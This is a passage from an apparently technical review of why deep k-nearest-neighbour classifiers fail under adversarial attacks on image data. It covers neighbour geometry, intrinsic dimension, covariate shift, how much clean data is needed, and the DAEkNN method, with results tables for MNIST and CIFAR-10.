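| Clean images | 95.53% | 98.91% | 98.20% | 96.75% |
| FGSM | 69.19% | 44.51% | 26.35% | 23.29% |
| PGD | not reported | 18.45% | 7.61% | 4.82% |

The network labelled 19.94% of the FGSM images and 3.89% of the PGD images correctly, so by layer 13 the neighbours were nearly as inaccurate as the network. Unlike on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images peaked at layer 7, and the later layers lost robustness without becoming more accurate on clean images.

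Another of their experiments compares neighbours from pixels with neighbours from features. Asadi and colleagues' defence alters the layer-13 features of an attacked image so that the correlations between them match those of a clean image. The defence works only if that clean image is a suitable one, and they tried several ways of choosing it:

| How they chose the clean image | Accuracy after the defence |
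|---|---|
| Closest in pixels | 91.36% |
| Closest in layer-7 features | 37.11% |
| Closest in layer-10 features | 21.14% |
| Closest in layer-13 features | 19.64% |
| Random image of the correct class | 90.54% |

The closest image in pixels worked about as well as a random image of the correct class, presumably because it usually belonged to that class. Neighbours chosen in late layers were of little use, although they also came from clean data. However, digits are an easy case for pixel search, and these attacks targeted the network rather than the search.

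### Uninformative neighbours and wrong-class neighbours

Clean neighbours can give an attacked input the wrong label in two ways. First, if the input lands where stored examples are sparse, its neighbours may be uninformative. Suppose an attacked 5 has five neighbours, all about 50 away, with the labels 3, 8, 5, 3 and 1. The classifier outputs 3 only because two distant examples happen to share that label.

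The input may instead land in the middle of another class. An attacked 3 might have five neighbours that are all about 0.5 away and all labelled 8, so the vote is unanimous but wrong. The distances to these neighbours are also typical of a clean input.

Wang and colleagues' argument about distance applies best when the neighbours are uninformative. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score also suits this case, because mixed labels among the neighbours lower it. But an input would get a high score if its neighbours at every layer searched all belonged to the same wrong class.

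The DkNN's adversarial accuracy of 0.06% helps to tell these failures apart. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so neighbours with labels unrelated to the image would still give the right answer about 10% of the time. The DkNN's accuracy was far lower, which means its neighbours consistently had wrong labels. Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy below chance (4.82%) under PGD at layer 13.

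An accuracy below chance doesn't prove that the wrong neighbours were close. For example, if class A is at 0 on a line and class B is at 10, an input at 100 gets the label B even though the nearest example is 90 away. Checking whether attacked images land inside another class requires looking at where their features are.

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) plots CIFAR-10 features from the layer just before a network's output. In an undefended network, attacked trucks misclassified as birds ended up in the centre of the clean birds. A thousand attacked deer images split into groups by the wrong class the network assigned them. Adversarial training moved some attacked images away from the wrong class, but most stayed inside it.

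For an undefended network, these plots favour wrong-class neighbours as the explanation. However, they were made with t-SNE, which reduces the features to two dimensions. It is designed to keep close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, so the plots are better evidence of which images are neighbours than of how far apart they are.

Zhou and colleagues measured wider scatter in attacked features, which seems to support the explanation that the neighbours are uninformative. But they averaged the scatter over whole batches, and a batch could contain both kinds of failure. Recording a and b for each image before and after an attack would test this more directly. A large increase in both distances would suggest that the image had moved into a sparse region. A small b and a much larger a would show that it had moved into another class.

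### When the label no longer follows from the features

If attacked images of trucks land among clean images of birds in feature space, the change there is no longer a pure covariate shift. Each attacked image keeps its correct label, so p(y|x) is unchanged. But the DkNN uses the features z instead of the image x, and p(y|z) can change.

Suppose 99 of every 100 clean images in a small region of feature space are birds, but under attack, 90 of every 100 images that land there are trucks and the other 10 are birds. The probability that an image with these features is a bird drops from 99% to 10%, even though no image's correct label has changed.

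The explanation is that different images can share the same features. For a given z,

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) · p(x|z),

where the sum runs over all the images x whose features are z. The attack leaves p(y|x) alone but changes p(x|z), the mix of images that produce those features. If every image had unique features, the sum would have a single term and p(y|z) could not change. A neighbour vote would still face the same problem, because it pools the labels of nearby examples and the attack changes the mix of images in the whole neighbourhood.

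This argument follows from the definitions, and the figures of 99% and 10% are invented. Mao and colleagues present plots that support it, but they do not discuss covariate shift. Wang and colleagues describe the problem only as covariate shift.

Reweighting the clean examples would still give the label "bird" in the region above, because nearly all the clean examples there are birds. The reference set would need correctly labelled trucks in that region, which attacked copies of the training trucks could provide.

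No reference set can correct every error. If an attacked truck and a clean bird have identical features, the classifier must give them the same label, so at least one will be wrong. Telling them apart would require a different set of features.

Mao and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of a clean image of its own class and away from those of the closest clean image of another class in the same training batch. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy against twenty-step PGD rose from 45.72% with ordinary adversarial training to 51.59%, while its standard accuracy fell from 87.14% to 86.21%. They tested the network's own predictions rather than a neighbour vote.

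### Why high intrinsic dimension makes neighbours easier to change

A neighbour search can also be fragile simply because many stored examples are almost equally far from the input. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, connect this to local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of examples grows with distance from a point. If examples are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number inside it by 2² = 4. In m dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 2ᵐ. Given n₁ examples within radius r₁ and n₂ within r₂, one can therefore estimate the dimension as

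m = ln(n₂/n₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

The local intrinsic dimension is the limit of this quantity as both radii shrink towards zero. It can be much smaller than the number of features, because data usually fill only a small part of the available space.

In 30 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of examples within it by about a billion. Almost all the examples within any given radius therefore lie near its edge, at similar distances from the centre. In m dimensions, the k-th neighbour is only about k^(1/m) times as far away as the first.

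Under the (b − a)/2 condition, the distance an input can safely move shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the nine closest examples belong to the right class and the tenth, at distance b = 10, belongs to a wrong one. In two dimensions, the closest example is at a distance a of about 3.2, so the input can safely move by (10 − 3.2)/2 = 3.4. In 40 dimensions, a is about 9.4 and the safe distance is 0.3.

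Amsaleg and colleagues prove a theorem about an attacker who moves an input straight towards its k-th nearest neighbour. If the reference set is large enough and the data are smooth, that neighbour becomes the closest, in expectation, once the input has travelled more than a fraction 1 − (2k)^(−2/m) of the distance, where m is the number of dimensions. For the hundredth neighbour, this threshold is 41% of the distance in 20 dimensions, 23% in 40 and 12% in 80.

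Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on artificial data with between 10,000 and a billion stored points. The necessary movement shrank as the dimension rose and as the number of points grew. They also tested it on network features of CIFAR-10, using 50,000 training images as the reference set and 10,000 test images as inputs. Test images in regions of higher dimension again needed less movement, but the decline was slower than the formula predicts, and some images needed more movement than it allows. They attribute this to the reference set being too small for a theorem about very large samples.

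Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, gives a more precise result for moving a stored example towards the input. To raise it from rank k₁ to a closer rank k₂, the typical fraction of the distance is

1 − (k₂/k₁)^(1/m) ≈ ln(k₁/k₂)/m.

In 30 dimensions, a shift of about 7% of the hundredth neighbour's distance is enough to make it the tenth. The required shift depends on the ranks only through a logarithm, so the dimension usually matters more. Furon measured dimensions often above 30 in CIFAR and ImageNet features from a network with 2,048 features per image.

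Furon also shows that a movement larger than this fraction succeeds only with some probability, correcting the claim in Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, that success is certain. By Furon's formula, a movement of exactly the typical fraction succeeds a little less than half the time in the example above.

These results concern the ranks of neighbours, but an attacker wants to change the label. If a network's features keep the classes well apart, hundreds or thousands of examples from the right class may be closer to the input than the first one from a wrong class. Furon finds that the formula underestimates how much movement is needed when the nearest examples follow a different distribution from those farther away, and well-separated classes could cause this. The attacker also needs a real image with the desired features,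 which Furon points out may not exist.

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) collects several other theories that link high dimension to adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) object in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that researchers rarely test the assumptions of such theories. The basic effect is well supported for nearest neighbours, but how much of the DkNN's failure it explains is unknown. The effect doesn't require attacked images to be unusually far from the clean data, so it could cause errors without the large shift that Wang and colleagues describe.

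In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) try to keep the neighbours themselves stable. They define the retrieval radius as the largest ρ such that no perturbation of length ρ or less changes the set of k nearest neighbours. They argue that an ordinary feature search guarantees almost no radius, because two stored images at nearly the same distance can swap places after a tiny change. Keeping the same neighbours is a stricter requirement than keeping the same label, since swapping two images of the same class doesn't affect the vote.

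Ghosh and colleagues compare images by their response to a small patch instead of by distance. For each query, they fine-tune the network to put the patched query in an extra, artificial class. They then add the patch to every stored image and rank the images by the probability of that class. They claim a retrieval radius of at least γ/(2L), where γ is the margin by which the patched query falls into the artificial class and L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

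The proof keeps the fine-tuned network fixed while the query changes. But an attacker would submit an already altered image, and the fine-tuning would adapt the network to that image. The proof doesn't cover this case. The experiments, on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections, added noise to the queries rather than adversarial perturbations.

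## Would more clean data solve the problem?

More clean data can make a nearest-neighbour classifier robust if the classes are well separated and the attacker's perturbations are small compared with the gap between them. If the classes overlap, some vulnerability remains however large the reference set is, and with a fixed number of neighbours, extra data can increase that vulnerability. Even in the favourable case, the theory requires far more examples than any image collection contains, because the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

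### A fixed number of neighbours

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies what happens to a k-nearest-neighbour classifier as its clean reference set grows. It considers two classes, 0 and 1, and writes η(x) for the probability that input x has label 1. It tracks the robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

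They prove that if k stays fixed, this radius shrinks to zero wherever the label is uncertain, meaning that η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. (The theorem also needs clean inputs to have a density around x and η to be continuous there.)

Suppose k = 5 and 90% of the examples around x have label 1. Five neighbours from that area have a majority of 0s only about 0.9% of the time, so a single vote is very reliable. But the attacker can choose where the vote takes place by moving x. Within a short distance of x, a large reference set contains many separate groups of five neighbouring examples, and about 1 in 117 of them has a majority of 0s. With 350 such groups, the chance that at least one has a majority of 0s is about 95%, and the attacker only has to move x into the middle of such a group. With more data, the same space contains more groups, so the nearest one with a majority of 0s is closer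 to x.

Standard accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. If the best possible classifier makes errors on 5% of clean inputs, a one-neighbour classifier with unlimited data still labels at least 90.5% of them correctly. Yet its robustness radius is zero wherever labels are uncertain.

The theorem concerns the limit of infinite data, and how much data it takes for the theorem to matter depends on k and on how uncertain the labels are. With k = 75, the value Papernot and McDaniel use, and 90% of the nearby labels in agreement, only about one group of 75 neighbours in 10¹⁸ would have the wrong majority, so no real reference set would contain one. If only 60% of the labels agree, about one group in 26 would have the wrong majority.

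### Letting k grow with the reference set

A larger k makes bad groups rarer, so k could grow along with the reference set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k is at least of order √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n the size of the reference set, the robustness of k-nearest neighbours approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. That classifier always outputs the more probable label, so it has the highest possible standard accuracy. When k is this large, the share of 1s is close to its expected value simultaneously in every ball that contains k examples, so the attacker has no bad group to find.

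CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. Ignoring constants, that gives

k ≈ √(3,072 × 50,000 × 10.8) ≈ 40,800,

or 82% of the reference set. With two classes of 25,000 images, such a vote would leave out only the 9,200 images farthest from the input, and the winner would simply be the class with fewer images among those 9,200. For k to fall to 1% of the reference set, n would have to reach about 620 million. The exact condition also divides by a margin that shrinks towards zero, which pushes k higher still.

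Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call this k too high for practical use and leave open whether it has to be so high. A later result suggests that the answer depends on how robustness is defined. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) let the protected region around an input grow with its distance from the other class, whereas the earlier theorem uses one radius everywhere. Under their definition, k must grow faster than log n, and this is sufficient if k/n tends to zero. For slower growth, they give a counterexample in which inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x.

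The logarithm arises because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with k, while the number of different neighbour sets an attacker could reach grows only as a power of n. That power depends on the dimension. Balls in d dimensions can pick out up to roughly nᵈ⁺¹ different sets from n examples, so by this crude count k should be of order d log n, which is about 33,000 for CIFAR-10 pixels. The count includes many sets that no real image would produce, so a much smaller k may well be enough. The asymptotic result doesn't give a value of k for a reference set of 50,000.

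### When every label is certain

More clean data helps much more when labels are certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that k-nearest neighbours with a fixed k is then robust in the interior of each class, given enough clean data. Suppose an attacker can move an input x of class 1 to any point within distance r. Each of these points has a smallest ball around it that contains a share p of the clean distribution. If every such ball contains only class 1, a large enough reference set will have at least k examples in each, so the vote will be right everywhere within r.

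The theorem comes with a formula for how many clean examples are enough. For k = 5, p = 1% and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it gives about 10²⁰. This bound is far from tight. Even in two dimensions the formula gives about 160 million, when a few thousand would probably be enough. The theorem therefore establishes that clean data can be enough in principle, but the formula is little help in planning a reference set.

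### Covering the data with clean examples

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes the favourable case more concrete by assuming that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, photographs of one object at every angle form a curve in pixel space. The attacker can move any point on a surface by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of each surface.

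Let g be the smallest gap between two classes, and suppose the reference set is dense enough that every clean point has a stored example of its own class within distance δ. A one-neighbour classifier then labels the whole band correctly if δ is small enough:

1. An attacked input q is at most ε away from a clean point x of its own class.
2. Some stored example of that class is at most δ away from x, and therefore at most ε + δ away from q.
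3. Every example of another class is at least g away from x, and therefore at least g − ε away from q.
4. The nearest stored example has the right label as long as ε + δ < g − ε, which means δ < g − 2ε.

This applies the (b − a)/2 condition to every clean point. If the classes are 2 apart and ε = 0.5, the stored examples can be up to 1 away from the clean points they cover.

The argument contradicts the strong form of Wang, Chen and Hero's second claim, that a clean reference set must misrepresent attacked inputs. Nearly all of the band lies away from the clean data. By a formula of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, for a flat two-dimensional sheet in 3,072 dimensions, the balls of radius δ around a covering grid of examples fill at most about 0.1% of the band of the same width. Clean neighbours still give the right label in the rest of the band, because moving a point straight off a flat sheet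 increases its distances to all the examples on the sheet without changing their order.

In one experiment, an attack moved inputs off the clean data, but their nearest clean neighbours almost always still had the correct label. The researchers placed two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, stored 1,000 examples of each, and added up to 500 dimensions in which the clean data did not vary. They then trained networks on these points and attacked them with FGSM. With one added dimension, 88% of the perturbations pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the data. With 10, 100 and 500 added dimensions, the share was between 93% and 97%. The networks became steadily less robust as dimensions were added, but a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same attacked points almost perfectly.

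The stored examples lie so close together on the circles that, by the covering argument, no attack on the neighbour search can succeed up to an ε of about 0.9. Without that argument, the result would be weak evidence that the neighbour search is robust, because these attacks targeted the networks.

A second experiment used two flat 20 by 20 sheets, 2 apart. With 450 stored examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled all attacked test points at every budget tested. A network adversarially trained at ε = 1 still failed at smaller budgets, and even with 6,498 training examples it was less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

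### How many examples a cover takes

On the two sheets, halving δ from 1 to 0.5 raised the number of examples from 450 to 1,682, and halving δ again raised the number to 6,498. Each halving takes about four times as many examples on a two-dimensional sheet and would take about a billion times as many on a 30-dimensional surface. The number of dimensions in the surrounding space makes no difference.

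Furon's estimates of intrinsic dimension for image features were often above 30, so 30 is a reasonable figure to try. Suppose a class fills a 30-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, no wider than the gap to the next class. Covering it with δ = 1 takes about 10²² examples on a regular grid, and comparing volumes gives a minimum of about 5 × 10¹³ for any arrangement. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the condition on δ is sufficient but not always necessary. A sparser reference set may therefore still work.

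The argument also needs the classes to be more than 2ε apart, measured by the same distance the classifier uses for its search. A DkNN can fail this condition even if the images satisfy it. In the earlier example of a network with the single feature z = u + 5v, the attack moved a class A input to z = 5.5. Suppose clean examples of class A fill the range from z = 0 to z = 4 and those of class B fill the range from 6 to 10. The attacked input is then 1.5 from the nearest possible class A example and 0.5 from the nearest possible class B example. Storing more clean examples only fills these ranges more densely, so the classifier still mislabels the input as class B.

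Comparing raw pixels avoids this stretching, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested a nearest-neighbour classifier that does so on MNIST. Against perturbations that targeted an adversarially trained network, nearest neighbours did about as well as the network up to ε = 0.3, the largest perturbation used in the network's training. At ε = 0.5, nearest neighbours were still 78% accurate, while the network's accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then attacked nearest neighbours directly by moving each digit away from its neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes, which fooled nearest neighbours but not the network.

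Some of these altered digits had started to look like the class they were moved towards. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think most people would read one of them as an 8, though the network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. Some of the nearest-neighbour classifier's apparent errors may therefore be correct labels, as Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with human labellers would suggest at budgets this large.

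### When attacked inputs leave the region of the clean data

The theory of covariate shift gives less reason for optimism than the covering argument. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) analyses how much labelled examples from one distribution help to classify inputs from another when p(y|x) is the same in both. The paper does not discuss attacks, but its result applies if the stored examples come from a clean distribution P and the inputs from a fixed attacked distribution Q.

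They compare the two distributions in small balls around the inputs from Q. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · rᵞ

for practically every input x from Q and every radius r, with distances scaled so that the data have diameter 1. Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and P and Q give the probability that an example falls in it. Some cases show what the number means:

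- If clean examples are never much rarer than attacked ones, γ is 0.
- If the attacked inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the clean region, γ is the difference in dimension.
- If some of the attacked inputs fall where there are no clean data at all, γ is infinite.

The value of clean data depends on γ. If Q is spread fairly evenly over d dimensions and η changes at most in proportion to distance, then n clean examples are worth about n^((d+2)/(d+2+γ)) examples from Q, up to constants. With d = 2 and γ = 4, 50,000 clean examples are worth about 220 attacked ones. As γ grows, this number falls towards 1. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no classifier can guarantee better in general, and that k-nearest neighbours with a suitable k does this well.

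Attacks can easily make γ infinite. If all the clean data lie on the line v = 0 and the attacker raises v to 0.1, a ball of radius 0.05 around an attacked input contains no clean examples, no matter how many we collect. More data can bring the nearest clean neighbour closer, but never closer than 0.1. By this measure, extra clean data would be almost no help.

Yet 450 clean examples were enough to label the attacked points around the two flat sheets, which also lie outside the clean region. The two results differ in what they assume about labels. The transfer exponent describes the worst case over every smooth way of assigning labels, and these assignments can vary widely away from the clean data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that an attacked input keeps the label of the clean point it came from, and that the classes are more than 2ε apart. Under these assumptions, the nearest clean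 surface determines an attacked input's label even where there are no clean data.

The transfer exponent lends support to Wang, Chen and Hero's third claim, that storing adversarial examples helps. When γ is infinite, even a few labelled examples from Q can improve the classifier considerably. But the stored examples would have to resemble the ones the classifier will face, and the attacker has some control over whether they do.

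### An error that more data cannot remove

If the classes meet with no gap between them, some error under attack is unavoidable. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) calculate how low the excess risk can go for any classifier trained on n clean examples. Excess risk is the error rate under the worst perturbations of length up to r, minus the lowest possible error rate without an attack.

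Two properties of the data determine the answer. The smoothness s describes how quickly η can change, and s = 1 means that it changes at most in proportion to distance. The margin exponent α describes how rare ambiguous inputs are: the share of inputs for which η is within t of 1/2 is at most of order tᵅ. If αs is less than 1 and the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best achievable excess risk in the worst case is, up to constants,

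n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+d)) + r^(s(1+α)/(s+1)).

The first term shrinks as the reference set grows, but the second depends only on the attack radius and the data. For r = 0.01, s = 1 and α = 0.5, the second term is 0.01^0.75, or about 0.03. An attacker who can move inputs by 1% of the range of each feature could therefore add about 3 percentage points of error, up to an unknown constant. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that this error remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

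The error comes from places where the more probable label changes back and forth over a short distance. In a stretch of width h that contains such a change, the classifier can assign a single label throughout, which causes ordinary errors of order hˢ⁺¹. Or it can follow the change, which leaves every input within r of the border open to attack and causes error of order r. With s = 1 and r = 0.01, the two errors are equal at h = 0.1. For α = 0.5, the data can contain about h^(−0.5) ≈ 3.2 such stretches. At 0.01 each, they add up to the 0.03 above.

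The benefit of more clean data depends heavily on the dimension. With the same s and α, the two terms are equal at n = 10,000 in two dimensions and at n = 10³² in thirty. In thirty dimensions, ten times as much data lowers the first term by only about 10%. For data like images, the first term, which reflects the shortage of examples, would still exceed the unavoidable term even if datasets grew enormously.

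These results are consistent with the covering argument, because Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that clean inputs fill the whole space and leave no gap between classes. If the gap were wider than 2r and there were no uncertainty in the labels, the unavoidable loss would disappear. Experiments are needed to tell which assumptions fit photographs better, and the answer may differ between pixels and features.

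The lower limit applies to every classifier, including k-nearest neighbours, but the one that reaches it is a local polynomial classifier, which divides the space into boxes and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. To resist attacks with r = 0.01 and s = 1, the boxes have to be about 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius. Like a large k, wide boxes make the classifier average over a region much larger than the attacker can cross.

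The extra averaging can reduce standard accuracy. In one dimension, with s = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 1/√n, a classifier with the best possible rate on clean inputs has an adversarial excess risk of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) for the most robust one. At n = 50,000, the first risk is about 1.6 times the second, ignoring constants.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also tested their classifier on 569 breast-cancer cases described by three features. Its average error over attack radii from 0 to 0.08 was 6.4%, compared with 8.9% and 9.6% for two nearest-neighbour methods that remove examples from the reference set, and 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained networks.

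### Kernel machines trained on clean images

Experiments with kernel machines give a practical check on whether stored clean examples must fail. A kernel machine scores an input x by

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the training examples xᵢ, K measures similarity and the weights wᵢ come from training. It works like a nearest-neighbour vote in which every stored example takes part and nearby ones usually count for more. Unlike a plain vote, it learns how much weight each example should have.

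In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image collections, including CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and three tabular datasets. For the images, they used gradient attacks with full knowledge of the model, and gradient-free attacks to check that any resistance wasn't merely due to obscured gradients.

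Kernel machines trained only on clean data were consistently more robust than networks with standard training. The difference reached 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks and 70 in some binary tasks, at nearly the same standard accuracy. The kernel machines were about as robust as adversarially trained networks on some collections and at some budgets, but not all.

Yadav and colleagues also took 388 FashionMNIST images that every model labelled correctly and searched for the smallest perturbation of each image that would make each model misclassify it. The median perturbation they found was larger for a kernel machine trained on clean data than for two networks adversarially trained at ε = 8/255.

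Earlier work had found some kernel classifiers fragile, and Yadav and colleagues report that the Gaussian kernel is robust only with proper tuning. The choice of similarity measure therefore matters even when the stored examples are all clean. Yadav and colleagues also tested recursive feature machines, which learn over repeated rounds which input directions should count most towards similarity. These machines kept nearly all the robustness of ordinary kernel machines, but further rounds of feature learning could reduce it. The training images stayed clean, so the loss must have come from the learned similarity, much as the DkNN lost robustness in later layers while its reference set stayed the same.

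## What happens when adversarial examples are added to the reference set?

Adding adversarial examples to the reference set raised adversarial accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but changing the network's features raised it far more. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained features raised adversarial accuracy from 0.06% to 46.66% with only clean images in the reference set, and adding adversarial examples then raised it to 50.48%. When other researchers added adversarial examples to the reference sets of classifiers that search the raw inputs, the classifiers usually became easier to attack.

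### How DAEkNN works

Wang and colleagues call their method Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors, or DAEkNN. It combines a network hardened by adversarial training with a second reference set of attacked images. The preparation goes as follows:

1. Train the network adversarially, with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST.
2. Attack every clean training image with PGD, using the finished network's weights, and store the result under the image's original label. The budget for these copies, which Wang and colleagues call the hardening strength, is 8 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST.
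3. Compute the features of both sets of images at the chosen layers.

To label a new input, DAEkNN carries out two searches at each of those layers:

1. Find the K closest clean examples and, separately, the K closest adversarial examples.
2. For each group, compute the share of the K labels that belongs to each class.
3. Multiply each group's shares by a weight that is larger for the closer group.
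4. Add up the results over both groups and all layers, and output the class with the highest total.

Let d_b be the distance from the input to its clean neighbours and d_a the distance to its adversarial neighbours. The weights are

ω_a = e^(d_b) / (e^(d_a) + e^(d_b)) for the adversarial group, and

ω_b = e^(d_a) / (e^(d_a) + e^(d_b)) for the clean group.

Each group's weight has the other group's distance in its numerator, so it grows as the other group gets further away. The two weights sum to 1. Wang and colleagues don't specify how to turn K distances into a single number, but the average would be a natural choice.

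Suppose an attacked image of a 3 has clean neighbours at distance 2 and adversarial neighbours at distance 1, with K = 5 and a single layer. The adversarial weight is e²/(e¹ + e²) = 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the clean group. The clean neighbours are four 8s and one 3, and the adversarial neighbours are four 3s and one 8. The totals are

- for the digit 3: 0.73 × 4/5 + 0.27 × 1/5 = 0.64
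- for the digit 8: 0.73 × 1/5 + 0.27 × 4/5 = 0.36

DAEkNN therefore outputs 3, while a DkNN with the same clean neighbours would output 8.

The weights depend only on the difference between the two distances. A clean distance of 0.2 and an adversarial distance of 0.1 give the adversarial group a weight of 0.52, but distances of 20 and 10 give it 0.99995, although the ratio is the same. Multiplying all the features by ten would change the weights without changing the neighbours. In a layer where distances are large, the closer group almost entirely decides the vote. Where they are small, the two groups count about equally, and a confident wrong vote is hard to overturn. If all five clean neighbours are 8s and the adversarial neighbours are three 3s and two 8s, the digit 3 wins only if the adversarial group is closer by more than 1.6.

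With K = 1 and one layer, DAEkNN gives the same label as a single search through the combined clean and adversarial sets, because the closer of the two neighbours always has the larger weight. With a larger K, the results can differ, because a combined search might return only adversarial neighbours, whereas DAEkNN always counts votes from both sets.

DAEkNN also gives up much of the convenience of nearest neighbours. On a two-class CIFAR-10 problem, Hagai and Weiss measured 0.34 seconds to build the index for a one-neighbour search and 7,468 seconds for adversarial training with TRADES. DAEkNN needs a form of adversarial training and then an attack on every training image, and its reference set is twice the original size. Any later change to the network's weights would require new adversarial copies.

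### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested DAEkNN against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 80 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. They searched for neighbours using layers 2 and 3 of a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, and blocks 3 and 4 of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
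| Network, ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| Network, adversarial training | 98.40% | 62.28% | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| DkNN | 98.78% | 0.06% | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| DAEkNN | 97.90% | 68.26% | 78.44% | 50.48% |

On MNIST, adversarial training without neighbour search reached 62.28%, so the rest of the method added about 6 points, compared with almost 19 points on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, however, standard accuracy fell from 91.78% for the DkNN to 78.44% for DAEkNN. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, DAEkNN labels more images correctly than the DkNN only when attacked images make up more than about 21% of the total. Wang and colleagues summarise the trade-off by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is 0.12% for the DkNN and 61.43% for DAEkNN. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the lower accuracy, so it barely reflects the 13-point loss in standard accuracy.

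The adversarially trained network is also a weak baseline, since it was trained with a perturbation budget of 4 but attacked with a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8, and it did nearly as well against PGD as DAEkNN did, with a standard accuracy 9 points higher. The networks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it is quite possible that adversarial training with a budget matching the attack's would have done as well as DAEkNN without any neighbour search.

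*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that the best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71%. The figure comes from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses stronger attacks than ten-step PGD. The DAEkNN figures come from an attack on the network's own loss, and an attack on the neighbour search might lower them.

Some of the stored copies may also have the wrong label. The same paper reports a small study with human labellers, which estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Assuming that labels survive an attack is therefore less safe on CIFAR-10 than the earlier evidence suggested. If the same share applied to DAEkNN's copies, about 5,000 of the 50,000 would be mislabelled. The true share could be much lower, because it depends on the network under attack. If the network is easily fooled,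 PGD can cause an error without making the image resemble another class.

### How much comes from the new examples?

Wang and colleagues also tested DAEkNN on CIFAR-10 with one of its two parts missing. Together with the DkNN, which has neither part, this gives four combinations of features and reference set. The adversarial accuracies are:

| | Clean examples only | Clean and adversarial examples |
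|---|---|---|
| Features from ordinary training | 0.06% | 13.1% |
| Features from adversarial training | 46.66% | 50.48% |

Adversarially trained features account for most of the total gain of 50.42 points, whether they are introduced before or after the adversarial examples. With only clean examples in the reference set, these features added 46.60 points, and including adversarial examples then added another 3.82, about 8% of the total. When the adversarial examples were added first, using ordinary features, they added 13.04 points, about 26% of the total.

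Better features raised accuracy from almost nothing to nearly half in the left-hand column, even though the reference set held the same clean photographs in both cells. A gain this large is hard to explain if the main problem is that clean neighbours cannot represent attacked inputs.

The hardening strength in the right-hand column was 2 for the ordinary features and 8 for the adversarially trained ones, so the comparison is inexact. Wang and colleagues chose the lower value because an ordinary network's features for strongly attacked copies contain too little information about the correct class. They don't report results for the ordinary network at other strengths, so 13.1% may not be its best result.

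The problem probably arises because copies from several classes end up in the same part of feature space. In an ordinary network, attacked trucks, deer and cats that the network mistakes for birds may all land among the birds. An attacked truck would then have neighbours with a mixture of labels, and a clean bird would have copies from other classes nearby. The standard accuracies fit this explanation. Adding the copies lowered standard accuracy from 91.78% to 85.96% with ordinary features, even at a hardening strength of 2, but only from 79.90% to 78.44% with adversarially trained features.

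Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial training narrows the gap between the features of clean and attacked images. It may therefore have already removed much of the covariate shift that the copies were meant to address, which could also explain why the copies helped less with the better features.

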